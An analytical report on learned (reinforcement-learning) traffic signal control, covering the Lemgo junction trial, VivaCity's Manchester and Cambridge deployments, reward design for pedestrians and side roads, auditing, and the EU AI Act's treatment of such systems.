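When a tester finds a failure, anyone with the controller and the simulator can replay it. Gao and Liu's automated tests of one conventional controller recorded 13 clearances that were too short in 20 randomised runs, and in one run two conflicting movements were green together. The researchers then confirmed the fault by reading the code, which looked up clearance times in the wrong order. They tested the software without the cabinet's conflict monitor, which might have caught the overlapping greens. A near miss in a simulator is less conclusive, because the replay proves only that the controller chose those phases for that traffic. Whether real drivers would have come so close depends on how well the simulated drivers imitate them.

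A search that finds no faults is much weaker evidence than one that finds some. Only three of Gao and Liu's 17 faults first appeared in their automated tests. For self-driving cars, *Adversarial testing with reinforcement learning* found that a learned tester caused significantly more collisions than a random one, so a car could pass the random test and fail the learned one.

Random tests can support a statistical claim about how often a controller fails. If an auditor draws 1,000 days at random from a city's traffic records and the controller fails on none of them, it probably fails on fewer than 0.3 per cent of such days (three divided by the number of trials, at 95 per cent confidence). A learned tester that finds no failure in 1,000 difficult patterns does not support such an estimate, because it did not draw the patterns at random. But a learned tester may find a weak point that a random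 sample would almost certainly miss, so an auditor has reason to run both.

An auditor could check a tester by planting a fault in a copy of the controller, such as making it neglect one approach in heavy traffic, and seeing whether the tester finds the fault and how long it takes. If the tester misses planted faults, its failure to find any in the original controller is only weak evidence that there are none.

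A tester can find only the kinds of failure it can produce. Zhang and colleagues' search varies the traffic demand, so it would not reveal a weakness to false counts like the one in Hennepin County, where the demand was ordinary and the data were wrong. Re-training also creates a new controller, and if the builder re-trains on the dangerous demands and then tests on the same ones, a good score may show only that the new controller handles those demands. The auditor therefore has to run a new search and withhold some of the dangerous demands from the builder.

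## A learned controller at a real junction in Lemgo

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from simulators, but in 2022 researchers in Lemgo, a town in North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany, let a neural network choose the phases at a real junction. Fraunhofer IOSB-INA, an institute for industrial automation, worked on the project with the signal manufacturer Stührenberg and other partners from early 2020 to August 2022. The project was called KI4LSA, a German abbreviation for "artificial intelligence for traffic signals". According to the institute's closing press release, *Zukunft der Ampel wird weiter erforscht* (2022), nobody had used reinforcement learning at a real junction before. Others also claim to have been first.

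### A model of one junction

The junction has four approaches, each with a left-turn lane and a second lane for all other traffic. Most vehicles travel between west and east. Müller, Rangras and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, built a SUMO model of the junction called LemgoRL. They counted vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians there from 15:00 to 16:10, in five-minute periods and by direction of travel. From the counts they calculated the probability of a new arrival each second, so every training run had slightly different traffic. Buses followed the real timetable.

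The controller decides once a second, the usual cycle time of German signal equipment. Its discount factor of 0.98 halves the weight of a queue for every 34 seconds it lies in the future, so the controller has little incentive to avoid problems that take several minutes to build up.

The researchers trained PPO controllers for 2,000 runs each, tried 20 combinations of settings and kept the best. In simulation, vehicles waited 38 seconds on average with this controller, compared with 63 under a rule that served the longest queue and 96 under a fixed plan with the phase lengths of the junction's own afternoon program. Pedestrians waited 2 seconds, compared with 8 under the longest-queue rule and 16 under the fixed plan, but neither of those methods took pedestrians into account. All the traffic in these tests resembled a single afternoon rush hour.

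The reward at this stage was the negative of a weighted sum of queues and waiting times. Müller (2024), in *KI zur Steuerung von Lichtsignalanlagen*, a set of slides about the live trial, gives a simpler one:

reward = −(α₁ × vehicle travel time + α₂ × pedestrian travel time)

Suppose extending a green saves drivers a total of 40 seconds but delays pedestrians by a total of 60. With α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0.5, the reward rises by 40 − 30 = 10, so the controller learns to extend the green. If α₂ is 1 instead, the reward falls by 20 and the controller learns not to extend it. Müller does not give the values of the two weights, so an outsider cannot tell from the slides how the controller weighs drivers' time against pedestrians'.

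### From a safety layer to an action mask

Traffic engineers defined eight phases for the junction. In phase 1 every light is red. Phase 3 gives green to west–east vehicles, and phase 2 also lets pedestrians walk alongside them. Phases 7 and 6, respectively, do the same for north–south traffic. Each of the other three phases serves a single busy approach.

The network cannot request crossing greens, because no phase contains them, but it can request a permitted phase at the wrong moment. For example, pedestrians need at least 10 seconds of phase 2 to cross safely. In the first version of LemgoRL, a separate program, which the engineers wrote in commercial signal-planning software, served as a safety layer. Every second, the two worked as follows:

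1. The network requests a phase.
2. The safety layer checks whether the rules allow that change now, given the current phase and how long it has lasted.
3. If they do, the safety layer carries out the change with the required yellow and clearance times. If they do not, it keeps the current phase, or moves to the next one if the current phase has reached its maximum length.

A safety layer makes learning harder, because it can override the phase the network chose, and the network is then rewarded for the phase actually shown. Müller and Sabatelli (2022), in *Safe and Psychologically Pleasant Traffic Signal Control with Reinforcement Learning*, used action masking to rule out forbidden phases before the network chooses. Their software keeps a map of the permitted changes between phases, with a rule for each change that depends on the phases shown so far and their durations. Before each decision,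 it works out which phases are available, sets the probability of every other phase to zero, and rescales the rest to add up to 1.

Suppose the lights have been all red for the four seconds since phase 3 ended, and vehicles are waiting on the north–south road. Phases 6 and 7 may start only after more than six seconds of all-red, but the rules allow an immediate return to phase 3. A few more cars have just appeared from the west.

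| Phase | Network's probability | After the safety mask | After both masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, stay all red | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3, back to west–east | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 6, north–south with pedestrians | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 7, north–south vehicles only | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

Without a mask, the network's most likely choice is phase 7, which a safety layer would block. The safety mask removes phases 6 and 7 and divides the remaining probabilities by 0.40, so the most likely choice becomes a return to phase 3. This is legal, but drivers on the north–south road would see the other road stop and then start again. The second mask removes that option, so the lights stay red until phase 6 or 7 becomes available.

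### Legal switches that road users would find odd

Müller and Sabatelli saw this pattern, from phase 3 to all-red and back to phase 3, while training their controllers. It can earn the highest reward, because a platoon may arrive from the west during the six seconds of all-red, and serving it immediately avoids a new queue. They forbade it because it would stress drivers, and they cite research linking driver stress to less safe driving.

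They trained five networks with the safety layer, five with the safety mask and five with both masks, then tested all fifteen in simulation. The table gives the average for each group. The waiting times are the longest wait in each lane or at each crossing, averaged over the junction.

| Version | Vehicle wait (s) | Pedestrian wait (s) | Vehicle travel time (s) | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
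| Safety layer | 66 | 13.9 | 53.9 | −963 |
| Safety mask | 54 | 18.1 | 52.0 | −721 |
| Both masks | 60 | 14.2 | 52.8 | −757 |

Two of the five networks with the safety layer got stuck at poor performance during training, while none of the five with only the safety mask did. But pedestrians waited longer under every masked network than under any network with the safety layer. The reward weighted vehicle waiting at 0.8 and pedestrian waiting at 0.2, so networks that learned more effectively also favoured vehicles more.

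Forbidding the odd switches lowered the total reward by 5 per cent and lengthened vehicle travel time by less than a second. The results also varied less between training runs.

A reward includes only what its designers measure, so a controller that maximises it may do things they dislike but did not think to penalise. Müller argues that the psychological effects of switching are hard to express in a reward. A penalty for every switch would also discourage useful switches, and a long enough queue would still outweigh it. A mask rules out the unwanted sequence however long the queues are. It is also easier to audit, because anyone can read the rule and search a log of phases for violations. However, a mask prevents only odd behaviour that somebody has already noticed.

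Velasquez Ortiz, Lárraga Ramírez and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Noise Injection*, tried the other approach and penalized light changes, which they call flickers, in the reward. In simulations based on traffic in Aguascalientes, Mexico, their controller averaged 5 on a scaled count of changes, while three other learned controllers averaged about 22. This is weak evidence for the penalty, because the other learned controllers used the same reward. The count also includes changes that aren't premature, which is why a fixed-time plan scored 21.

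### From the simulator to the roadside

In *Bridging the Reality Gap of Reinforcement Learning based Traffic Signal Control*, Müller and Sabatelli (2023) trained controllers in SUMO and, as in Sim2Signal, tested them in a second simulator instead of on the street. The test used a model of the same junction in VISSIM, a commercial simulator with different driver behaviour and a more accurate road layout. With a plain PPO controller, vehicles waited 206 seconds on average. Domain randomisation, which varied drivers, traffic volume and detector errors during training, cut this to 137 seconds with almost no change for pedestrians. A form of meta-learning cut it to 98 seconds but made pedestrians wait about 40 per cent longer.

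Five extra training runs in VISSIM, meant to adapt the meta-learned network to its new surroundings, did not improve the average result. Müller and Sabatelli suggest that imperfect detectors are the cause, because the network then learns from an incorrect reward. The test included no conventional signal, so it does not show whether any of these controllers would have outperformed the one already at the junction.

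Detector errors were a practical concern in Lemgo. Müller and Sabatelli published a camera image from a rainy night in which the system missed a car. The team trained its image-recognition software partly on about 6,400 of its own pictures, all taken by day. The software recognised cars, lorries, buses and two-wheelers, but had no category for pedestrians.

The team mounted cameras and radar sensors on the signal masts. They could not lay new cables, so the data travelled by Wi-Fi, and one of the two frequencies they tried had dropouts. A small computer in an extra cabinet turned the images into traffic measurements, ran the neural network and sent the chosen phase to the existing Stührenberg controller as a request. Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's *KI4LSA Künstliche Intelligenz für Lichtsignalanlagen* (2023), a white paper on transferring the system to other towns, requires the existing controller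 to have separate safety logic that covers all the safety rules.

Keeping a separate safety layer is better for an audit, although Müller and Sabatelli argued in 2022 that masking made one unnecessary. The mask depends on software that the project added, and a fault in that software, such as a wrong record of how long a phase has lasted, could let an unsafe request through. The signal controller can reject that request without any information about the network, much as a conflict monitor responds to crossing greens whatever caused them.

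### What the live trial found

Müller reports nine comparisons between the learned controller and the conventional one, each lasting one to several hours. The team chose periods with very similar traffic volumes, some medium and some high. Average travel time was about 10 per cent lower under the learned controller.

The travel times came from the project's own cameras, which could not capture vehicles queuing beyond their field of view. The team therefore also examined Google data from moving vehicles for 300 metres in each direction. Müller says travel time fell there too, but gives no figure. The Google data check addresses Nguyen and colleagues' warning about vehicles held back beyond the detectors.

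Whether nine comparisons are enough depends on how much travel time varies under an unchanged signal. If two matched periods typically differed by 10 per cent for unrelated reasons, the average of nine comparisons would have a standard error of about 3.3 percentage points (10/√9), and a 10 per cent improvement would be hard to attribute to chance. If they typically differed by 20 per cent, the standard error would be about 6.7 points and the same improvement would be much less convincing. Müller does not report the nine individual results or their spread.

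The team also chose the periods itself, and matching them by traffic volume does not account for weather, roadworks or the number of lorries. Switching between the two controllers on randomly chosen days, fixed in advance, would have dealt with most of these problems.

Even if the improvement is real, its cause is uncertain. The learned controller had cameras and radar, while conventional signals, according to Müller, rely mainly on wire loops and simple cameras. The institute's white paper says that conventional programs also become less suited to the traffic as it changes over the years. Some of the 10 per cent could therefore have come from better detectors or from replacing an outdated program. The trial compared the whole new system with the whole old one, so it cannot show how much learning contributed.

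The published live results cover only vehicles. Pedestrian travel time was part of the reward, and several simulated versions had saved drivers time by making pedestrians wait longer. Yet neither the slides nor the press release includes pedestrian waiting times from the trial or any figures for near misses. None of the nine comparisons covered quiet periods, although project members found the shorter phases in light traffic more pleasant.

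The emission savings come only from simulation. Müller gives 10 to 20 per cent, calculated with a standard European handbook of vehicle emissions, and the press release gives 15 to 20 per cent for noise and pollutants. In the white paper, Fraunhofer IOSB-INA writes that the 10 per cent improvement on the street means 10 to 20 per cent lower emissions, and a reader could easily mistake the emissions figure for a measurement.

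The white paper is also inconsistent about how the controller would handle changing traffic. It lists adaptation to new conditions as a benefit but states that the network responds optimally only to situations it has learned. The project did not develop a method for updating the network, so the institute recommends repeating the whole training process when needed.

An outside researcher could repeat much of the simulation work, because the institute has published LemgoRL and its traffic counts, including camera counts from summer 2022. Checking the 10 per cent figure would require the travel times and signal logs from the nine comparisons, which are not on the white paper's list of published data.

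### From one signal to several

According to Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's *Project KI4LSA*, the original plan was to test a network of signals and evaluate the improvement with commuters and residents. The network would have had ten signals along one road, but fitting the equipment left time for only one. Jürgen Jasperneite, the institute's director in Lemgo, said that ten signals would have promised even greater savings. That is plausible, but the trial could not test it, because a single junction has no neighbours to coordinate with. Running several learned signals can also make traffic worse, as the Toronto simulation showed.

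Copying the Lemgo controller to another town would not be simple, because the institute expects every junction to need its own simulation and a newly trained network. The institute discussed the system with five nearby towns, and in four of them the signals under discussion came from manufacturers whose controllers the project had not tested. None of the towns had in-house expertise in artificial intelligence. The institute concluded that local authorities, and most of the bodies that approve signals, were not yet ready to assess such systems, so any approval would have relied heavily on the builder's account. The towns asked for a version of the German signal guidelines that covers learned control.

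The institute's next project, KISLEK, covered several junctions but went back to simulation. Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's *Project KISLEK* describes a model of a busy street in the centre of Bremerhaven, with real traffic data, a safety controller and a comparison with conventional control. The project ran from June 2024 to December 2025 with €141,254 of federal funding. A web search in early December 2026 found no published results.

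Researchers in Ingolstadt, Bavaria, gave their networks a narrower task. *Künstliche Intelligenz im Verkehrssystem Ingolstadts*, the KIVI Projektkonsortium's final report on a project that ran from 2020 to 2024, describes a learned controller that adjusts "T-times" instead of choosing phases. T-times are settings in the existing signal programs that determine when in the cycle a phase may change. The consortium chose this method because current signal equipment can carry it out safely and because it preserves existing green waves. Wire loops supply the data, and a traffic model converts their counts into the demand for the training simulations.

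*KI-basierte Verkehrsoptimierung* (Eckel, 2025), a presentation from the research institute Fraunhofer IVI, describes a version with one agent per junction. Each agent receives the number of cars in each lane at its junction and sets the junction's T-times. Its reward is based on an index of stops, waiting time and traffic volume. Eckel used a simulation of the city's road network and said in November 2025 that a test on real streets was realistic in the near future. Neither Eckel nor the consortium's account of the method gives performance figures, so it is not yet known how much the restriction to T-times reduces performance.

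The restriction makes the Ingolstadt agents easier to audit. The Lemgo network can request a different phase every second, whereas an Ingolstadt agent adjusts settings that signal engineers already use. An engineer could log the T-times, compare them with those in the old program, and use the existing control logic to work out how long traffic on a side street might have to wait.

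## Learned control on the street in Manchester and Cambridge

Two years before the Lemgo trial, a learned controller was running a junction on the edge of Manchester. Its maker, the London company Vivacity Labs (now VivaCity), sells camera sensors that recognise cars, buses, cyclists and pedestrians. It developed the controller in a three-year project with Transport for Greater Manchester (TfGM), the local transport authority, and a simulation company. The government agency Innovate UK paid part of the cost. The system later ran junctions in Cambridge. VivaCity and its partners have published gains from most steps of this work, ranging from almost nothing to 45 per cent.

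### From one junction to five

VivaCity installed the first controller in January 2020 on Manchester's Inner Ring Road, at the border with Salford, according to ITS International's *Vivacity demos AI junction control*. By September 2020 the system was running three neighbouring junctions, and Traffic Technology Today reported a plan to reach 20 by the end of 2021. The Greater Manchester trials covered 15 junctions over four years, according to Connecting Cambridgeshire, a local-government programme.

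In 2021 the company went from controlling three junctions independently to controlling five along one corridor with a single agent, which it had trained in a simulation of the whole area. Highways News published part of the company's conference paper on this work as *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals*. This is central rather than multi-agent control, so it avoids the problems that separate learners cause one another by changing their behaviour. However, the single agent has more options to choose from, because three phases at each junction give 3^5 = 243 combinations.

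An auditor of such a system has one network, one reward and one log to examine, and the log records every choice the central agent made for the junctions together. But the agent may change any signal in response to any sensor on the corridor. To explain a long red at the fifth junction, the auditor may have to vary the queues at the other four. A faulty camera at the first junction could also affect the lights at the fifth.

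The agent can also delay drivers on one street to save time for drivers on another. If its reward is based on total delay along the corridor, it can improve that reward by delaying side-road drivers at the second junction by 60 seconds in total to save drivers at the fourth 80 seconds. An auditor who examined only the second junction would find a delay with no apparent cause. VivaCity compares its five junctions to a SCOOT region, a group of signals that one SCOOT system times together. The comparison is fair, except that an engineer can read SCOOT's cycle, splits and offsets.

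### Alerts in place of constant watching

VivaCity's staff at first watched the controller all the time. To run it for longer, they wrote automatic alerts for technical faults and poor performance, and adjusted the thresholds until they trusted the alerts to catch every problem. In a 2021 test against the existing system, the controller ran the junction of Trinity Way and Great Ducie Street from 7am to 7pm without constant monitoring. The alerts went first to VivaCity's team.

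An alert catches only the conditions its designers thought to include. One that fires when more than 15 vehicles have queued for five minutes could miss a driver who waits alone on a side road for ten. An alert for any wait over three minutes would catch that case, but might fire so often at rush hour that staff ignored it. VivaCity's description gives no thresholds. A city could ask for them and test them on old logs to see which long waits they would have missed. A quiet side road is most at risk of such waits at night, when the controller was not running.

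The company also built a dashboard, which it describes with its partners in UKTIN's *Smart Junctions 5G* (2023), the final report of a later project in Salford. The dashboard displays the traffic, the signal controller's state, the agent's actions and any delay in the sensor data. The system stores the delay data for later analysis.

The Salford project tested whether a private 5G network could carry the sensor data. The software considers a new action every 0.6 seconds, and VivaCity rates data more than 1.8 seconds old as bad. On the ordinary 4G network, the data were recent enough 95 to 97 per cent of the time at two junctions, though one sensor had delays of up to 20 seconds. On the new 5G network, the data were recent enough 61 per cent of the time at a third junction.

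When a sensor drops out, the software substitutes a fail-safe value. According to UKTIN's report, this keeps the signal safe but leaves the controller effectively unable to detect vehicles or pedestrians. The report does not give VivaCity's fail-safe value, so an auditor would have to unplug a sensor to see whether people on that approach still got a green light, as they normally would at an actuated signal.

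### Choosing a reward

Researchers at VivaCity and a mathematician at the University of Warwick tested possible rewards before the controller's wider use. In *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control*, Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues (2020) simulated a real four-arm junction in Greater Manchester, with demand calibrated from three and a half months of sensor data. A DQN chose between a main-road phase and a side-road phase. Its inputs, which the real sensors could supply, were how full each detection area had been over the last 12 seconds and which phase was green.

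The rewards differ in what they measure and in the equipment they need:

- The queue reward is the negative of the number of waiting vehicles. Ordinary wire loops are enough for it.
- The waiting reward is the negative of the time that vehicles have spent stopped since the last decision, so the sensors must recognise individual vehicles.
- The delay reward also counts slow driving. A car at half the speed limit loses half a second every second.
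- The speed reward is the average speed of nearby vehicles, as a share of the limit.
- The throughput reward is the number of vehicles that have cleared the junction since the last decision.

The researchers left out pressure because it needs data from the roads beyond the junction. They trained ten controllers with each reward, kept the best and measured the average waiting time in seconds at three levels of traffic. The junction can just about serve the middle level.

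| Reward or rule | 1,714 vehicles an hour | 2,117 | 2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, scaled by demand | 6.1 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| Speed | 6.2 | 8.6 | 15.0 |
| Queue | 6.6 | 9.0 | 16.2 |
| Delay | 6.8 | 9.2 | 15.8 |
| Waiting | 6.6 | 11.9 | 26.3 |
| Throughput | 28.0 | 51.2 | 55.7 |
| Longest queue first (no learning) | 6.3 | 9.5 | 21.3 |
| Vehicle-actuated (no learning) | 8.7 | 14.8 | 27.9 |

Controllers trained to reduce waiting produced longer waits than controllers trained on speed or queues. One likely reason is that the waiting reward depends on how long an action lasts. If ten cars are waiting, extending the green by 0.6 seconds adds 6 seconds to the penalty, while a switch that takes 12 seconds until the next decision could add 120. The penalty for switching could therefore be twenty times larger even if the queue is the same. A queue reward is −10 in both cases, because it counts only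 the cars queued at the moment of the decision.

Speed's lead over queues is less certain. Each row describes the best of ten controllers, and the researchers picked it using the same tests that produced the published figures. The article does not show how much the ten differed, so a gap of one or two seconds could come from luck in training.

### Adding pedestrians

Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton (2020), in *Assessment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Modal Urban Traffic Control*, added a phase in which all the crossings are green and all traffic stops. The controller's only information about pedestrians was whether somebody had pressed the button. The reward became

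R = *a* × (vehicle reward) + *b* × (pedestrian reward), with *a* + *b* = 1,

and the researchers compared 30 versions. The table gives average waits in seconds for some of them. "Equal" means that vehicles and pedestrians had the same weight, and "95%" that pedestrians had 95 per cent of it.

| Reward or rule | Vehicles, normal traffic | Pedestrians, normal traffic | Vehicles, peak | Pedestrians, peak |
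|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and pedestrian waiting, scaled by demand | 8.2 | 15 | 10.9 | 16 |
| Queue | 7.9 | 16 | 10.7 | 18 |
| Waiting, equal | 7.8 | 41 | 14.7 | 110 |
| Waiting, 95% | 8.3 | 19 | 16.5 | 19 |
| Delay, equal | 6.4 | 850 | 8.6 | 850 |
| Delay, 95% | 7.9 | 26 | 11.4 | 30 |
| Longest queue first | 6.9 | 196 | 10.0 | 397 |
| Vehicle-actuated | 10.6 | 38 | 18.7 | 52 |

The delay reward with equal weights gave vehicles the shortest waits of all but left pedestrians waiting 849.52 seconds, or about 14 minutes, at every level of traffic. This is what one would expect if the crossings never turned green, since pedestrians who arrive evenly over a 30-minute run and never cross have waited 15 minutes on average by the end. The researchers say that such controllers rarely, if ever, served pedestrians.

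Raising the pedestrians' weight fixed most of the problem, but the right weight depended on the reward and would need to be retuned at each junction. Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton preferred speed and queue rewards because these worked with equal weights.

The published formula for the speed reward adds pedestrians' waiting time to vehicles' speed, so a controller that followed it would score better by keeping pedestrians waiting. The controllers served pedestrians well, so the software presumably subtracts the term, but an auditor who had only the article could not be sure. The pedestrian term also stops growing once it reaches 1, so waiting beyond that point does not change the reward. Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton write that some of the tested controllers later ran real traffic, but do not say which ones.

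### How a quiet side road loses its green

Drivers on a side road with few cars can suffer as the pedestrians did. Suppose a controller decides every ten seconds, and its reward is the negative of the total queue. One car waits on the side road, and three cars arrive on the main road every ten seconds. If the controller gives the side road a green light, main-road traffic has to stop, and the total queue at the next three decisions is 4, 6 and 3 before it clears. If it does nothing, the queue stays at 1 indefinitely.

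With a discount factor of 0.8, serving the side road costs

4 + 0.8 × 6 + 0.64 × 3 = 10.72,

while ignoring it costs 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. The controller therefore never serves the car. Two cars would not be enough either, since ignoring them costs 10 and serving them 11.72. The light changes only when a third car arrives. With a discount factor of 0.99, serving one car costs 12.88 and ignoring it costs 100, so it gets its green at once.

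Both reward studies used a discount factor of 0.8. Their controllers decide every 0.6 seconds while extending a green, so a reward just under two seconds away counts only about half as much as an immediate one. The simulated signal enforced minimum greens and clearance times but set no limit on how often the controller could extend a green.

The speed reward has the same weakness. If 19 cars drive at the limit and one is stopped on the side road, the average speed is 0.95 of the limit whether that driver has waited ten seconds or ten minutes. Average waiting times would hardly reveal the long wait either. A half-hour run at the lowest demand has about 857 vehicles, so a driver who waits five minutes adds 0.35 seconds to the average, which is less than the normal variation between runs. An auditor has to ask for the longest wait on each approach, and a city can rule the problem out by setting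 a maximum green time in the signal controller.

### MOVA, Surtrac and the question of tuning

Cabrejas-Egea, Zhang and Walton (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, compared learned controllers with two commercial systems, MOVA and Surtrac. Few researchers make such comparisons because the companies keep their software private. The study was academic, though Cabrejas-Egea had also worked on VivaCity's rewards. It used invented junctions in the simulator VISSIM and a reward based on queues. In Surtrac, an American system, each junction plans its own greens and sends the next one a forecast of approaching traffic.

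At a simple crossroads with no turning, total delay over an hour was 27,200 seconds under MOVA and 29,000 under Surtrac. Under three learned controllers it ranged from 21,300 to 28,300, so one of them was slightly worse than MOVA. At a junction with twelve lanes and eight phases, total delay was 71,200 seconds under the best learned controller and 165,500 under MOVA. The researchers describe this as about a third of MOVA's delay, but by their own figures it was 43 per cent.

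MOVA has many settings that an engineer is supposed to tune for each site, and the researchers caution that they used a working configuration without fine-tuning it. They add that the learned controllers were not fully tuned either. A later trial in Cambridge compared learned control with a carefully tuned MOVA.

### Why the published figures differ so much

The Greater Cambridge Partnership, a group of local councils and other bodies, approved a pilot in December 2020. According to Highways News' *New smart signal solution being trialled in Cambridge* and Greater Cambridge Partnership's *Smart Signals Pilot* (2021), it chose three junctions around Hills Road that ran under SCOOT and one, Robin Hood corner, that ran under MOVA. On 7 July 2021 VivaCity first controlled one of the junctions with Max Occupancy, a rule that serves the longest queue. This let the team check the equipment with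 a rule that is easy to understand before trying the learned controller.

| Published gain | Where | Compared with | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% less waiting | Simulation of six junctions, 2021 | Vehicle-actuated control | VivaCity |
| Up to 30% shorter journeys | Key routes in Greater Manchester, 2021 | Existing system | VivaCity |
| 23% shorter journeys | One Salford junction, 2021 | Existing system | VivaCity |
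| 13% shorter journeys | Two Salford junctions, 2022 | SCOOT | VivaCity |
| 5–6% shorter journeys | A pedestrian crossing in Salford, 2022 | SCOOT | VivaCity |
| Similar journey times, or 1% shorter | Cambridge, 2021–22 | Recalibrated MOVA; VivaCity also lists SCOOT and actuated control | VivaCity, with an outside evaluator |

Much of the spread comes from the choice of baseline. In the first reward study, the best controller cut waiting at the middle traffic level by 44 per cent relative to vehicle-actuated control, but by only 14 per cent relative to the longest-queue rule. The 45 per cent in the table is also relative to vehicle-actuated control, so it is about what one would expect.

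The percentage improvement also depends on what is measured. If a journey takes 55 seconds and 27 of them are spent waiting, then cutting the wait by 45 per cent saves 12 seconds, or 22 per cent of the journey. Over a longer stretch of road that takes 100 seconds, the same saving is 12 per cent.

The size of the gain may depend mostly on how well the old system was calibrated. VivaCity wrote in 2021 that SCOOT's performance often declines by up to 30 per cent over time because councils can't afford to recalibrate it. If this means that journeys become 30 per cent longer, recalibration alone would shorten them by 23 per cent (1 − 1/1.3), the same as the gain at the Salford junction. This may be a coincidence. VivaCity (2022) reports that journeys at the junction averaged 55 seconds under the old system (103,525 journeys) and 43 seconds under its own (57,660 journeys), but not when engineers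 had last calibrated the old system. In Cambridge, where engineers had recalibrated MOVA, the learned controller had almost no advantage.

A sample of this many journeys rules out chance differences between drivers, but not differences between days. In the 2022 figures for the pedestrian crossing, the learned controller ran on a Friday with 4G and on a Wednesday with 5G, and VivaCity compared each day with the same weekday over six weeks. Each result therefore seems to depend on a single day of learned control. If journey times normally vary by 5 per cent from one Friday to the next, a gain of 5 per cent is weak evidence that the controller helped. The partners also report that 5G journeys were 3 per cent shorter than 4G journeys, but this compares a Wednesday with a Friday, and they warn that the sample was small.

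VivaCity timed these journeys by matching scrambled number plates between its own sensors before and after the junctions, so the figures cover only vehicles. The easiest way to speed up vehicles at a pedestrian crossing is to make pedestrians wait longer, and the Salford report gives no pedestrian waiting times. VivaCity wrote in *Vivacity’s Smart Junctions Journey for Traffic Signals* (Future Transport News) that delay was its main measure and that it would add stopped time for pedestrians and cyclists later.

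VivaCity's *Hello Cambridgeshire and Peterborough!* reports that pedestrians in Cambridge spent 30 per cent less time waiting when the controller gave them priority. It is unclear from the page whether the 1 per cent gain for vehicles came from the same setting, so a city might not get both. The council had also planned to measure cyclists' waits and bus journey times, but neither VivaCity's page nor Connecting Cambridgeshire's summary includes results for them.

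The Cambridge trial is also the only one with an outside evaluation. In an account of a conference talk, VivaCity wrote that its algorithm had been independently evaluated against MOVA, but it did not name the evaluator. The findings it listed were about the sensors, for example that they were as accurate as wire loops by day and night, not the timing of the lights. The journey-time result comes from VivaCity's chief executive, Mark Nicholson, and from Connecting Cambridgeshire, which agrees that the system did as well as MOVA.

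VivaCity's 23 per cent figure has also been reported in three different ways. The Future Transport News article gives it as the average gain from real-world trials, VivaCity gave it in April 2022 as the result at a single junction, and an advertisement for the learned controller gives it as "up to 23%". Only the single-junction claim matches the published data. The difference matters financially to a council. UKTIN's *5G Enhanced Smart Junctions* (2023) values each 1 per cent off journey times at £45,000 a year for a junction with 16 million journeys. At that rate, 23 per cent would be worth about £1 million a year and the Cambridge result £45,000.

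### Who was first

In November 2020, a Traffic Technology Today headline called the Manchester junctions the "first ever" under AI control, and Connecting Cambridgeshire calls the system the first of its kind. In 2022, the institute behind the Lemgo trial said that nobody had used reinforcement learning at a real junction before. Aston University's *AI traffic light system could make traffic jams distant memory* (May 2022) made a similar claim for the university's own system.

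The dates contradict the Lemgo claim. VivaCity's controller was running in 2020, and Cabrejas Egea and colleagues wrote that year that the method had gone on to manage real traffic. Manchester may not have been first either. A council that believes it is buying the first system of its kind may not look for earlier trials whose results it could use.

### After the trials

The Salford project ended in July 2022, according to CiTTi Magazine's *Smart junctions 5G project cuts congestion and emissions in Manchester*. The project had fitted sensors along a corridor of nine junctions, but the learned controller ran only three of them in the published comparison. The partners concluded that the 5G network was too unreliable for real-time control.

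VivaCity then offered the learned controller to councils through its Early Adopter Programme. It promised to at least double each council's investment by contributing staff and equipment, and to provide monthly reports comparing the new system with the old and validation by an outside consultant. The reports and validation address the main weaknesses of the earlier figures, although the consultant's findings would help other cities only if somebody published them.

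Much of the company's later business has been in detection. Bdaily (2023) reported that its sensors can spot cyclists up to 70 metres from a crossing, and quoted a Leeds official who saw potential for giving buses priority. *Smart Signal Control*, a listing on the government's Digital Marketplace, describes the product as sensors that work with existing control systems. Highways News' *VivaCity wins inaugural exhibitors' award at JCT Traffic Signals Symposium* names the winning product as "Smart Signal Control: Detect". The trade body ITS UK advertised a training session, *Making the most of VivaCity sensors*, that covered loop emulation, in which a camera sends the same signal as a wire loop so an ordinary controller can use it.

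VivaCity still advertises a learned controller in *AI powered signal control*. The company trained it in simulation and says that it removes the need for manual intervention. VivaCity's sensors now monitor 12 junctions in Hindley and Chorlton, in Greater Manchester, according to ITS UK's *Greater Manchester 5G Smart Decarbonisation Network*. It is unclear whether a learned controller sets the lights at any of them, or still runs any of the junctions from the trials.

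Where a city uses only the sensors, the neural network counts road users and a conventional system such as SCOOT, MOVA or actuated control chooses the phases. An auditor can read that system's settings and check the counts against a video of the street. An engineer can then trace a long wait on a side road to either a wrong count or a setting that somebody chose.

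## What the law requires and what cities publish: the EU AI Act and Beijing

VivaCity and the Lemgo team chose what to publish about their trials. From December 2027, the European Union's AI Act (*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*) will require the builders of some AI systems to document much more. Its main duties apply to high-risk systems, and its Annex III lists the uses that make a system high-risk. Point 2 of the annex covers safety components in the management and operation of road traffic, so whether a learned signal controller is high-risk depends largely on whether it is a safety component.

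### Is a timing controller a safety component?

The Act's Recital 55 describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, "but which are not necessary in order for the system to function". A conflict monitor fits this description because the lights would run without it and it exists only to prevent harm. A learned controller fits less well, because the lights need something to choose the phases.

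Recitals only help to interpret the law. The binding definition of a safety component is in Article 3, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended in July. A component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure endangers people or property. The amendments exclude systems that serve only efficiency, performance optimisation or similar ends, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A controller built to shorten queues would probably not meet the purpose test, because the builder determines the intended purpose. Its classification would then depend on what happens when it fails.

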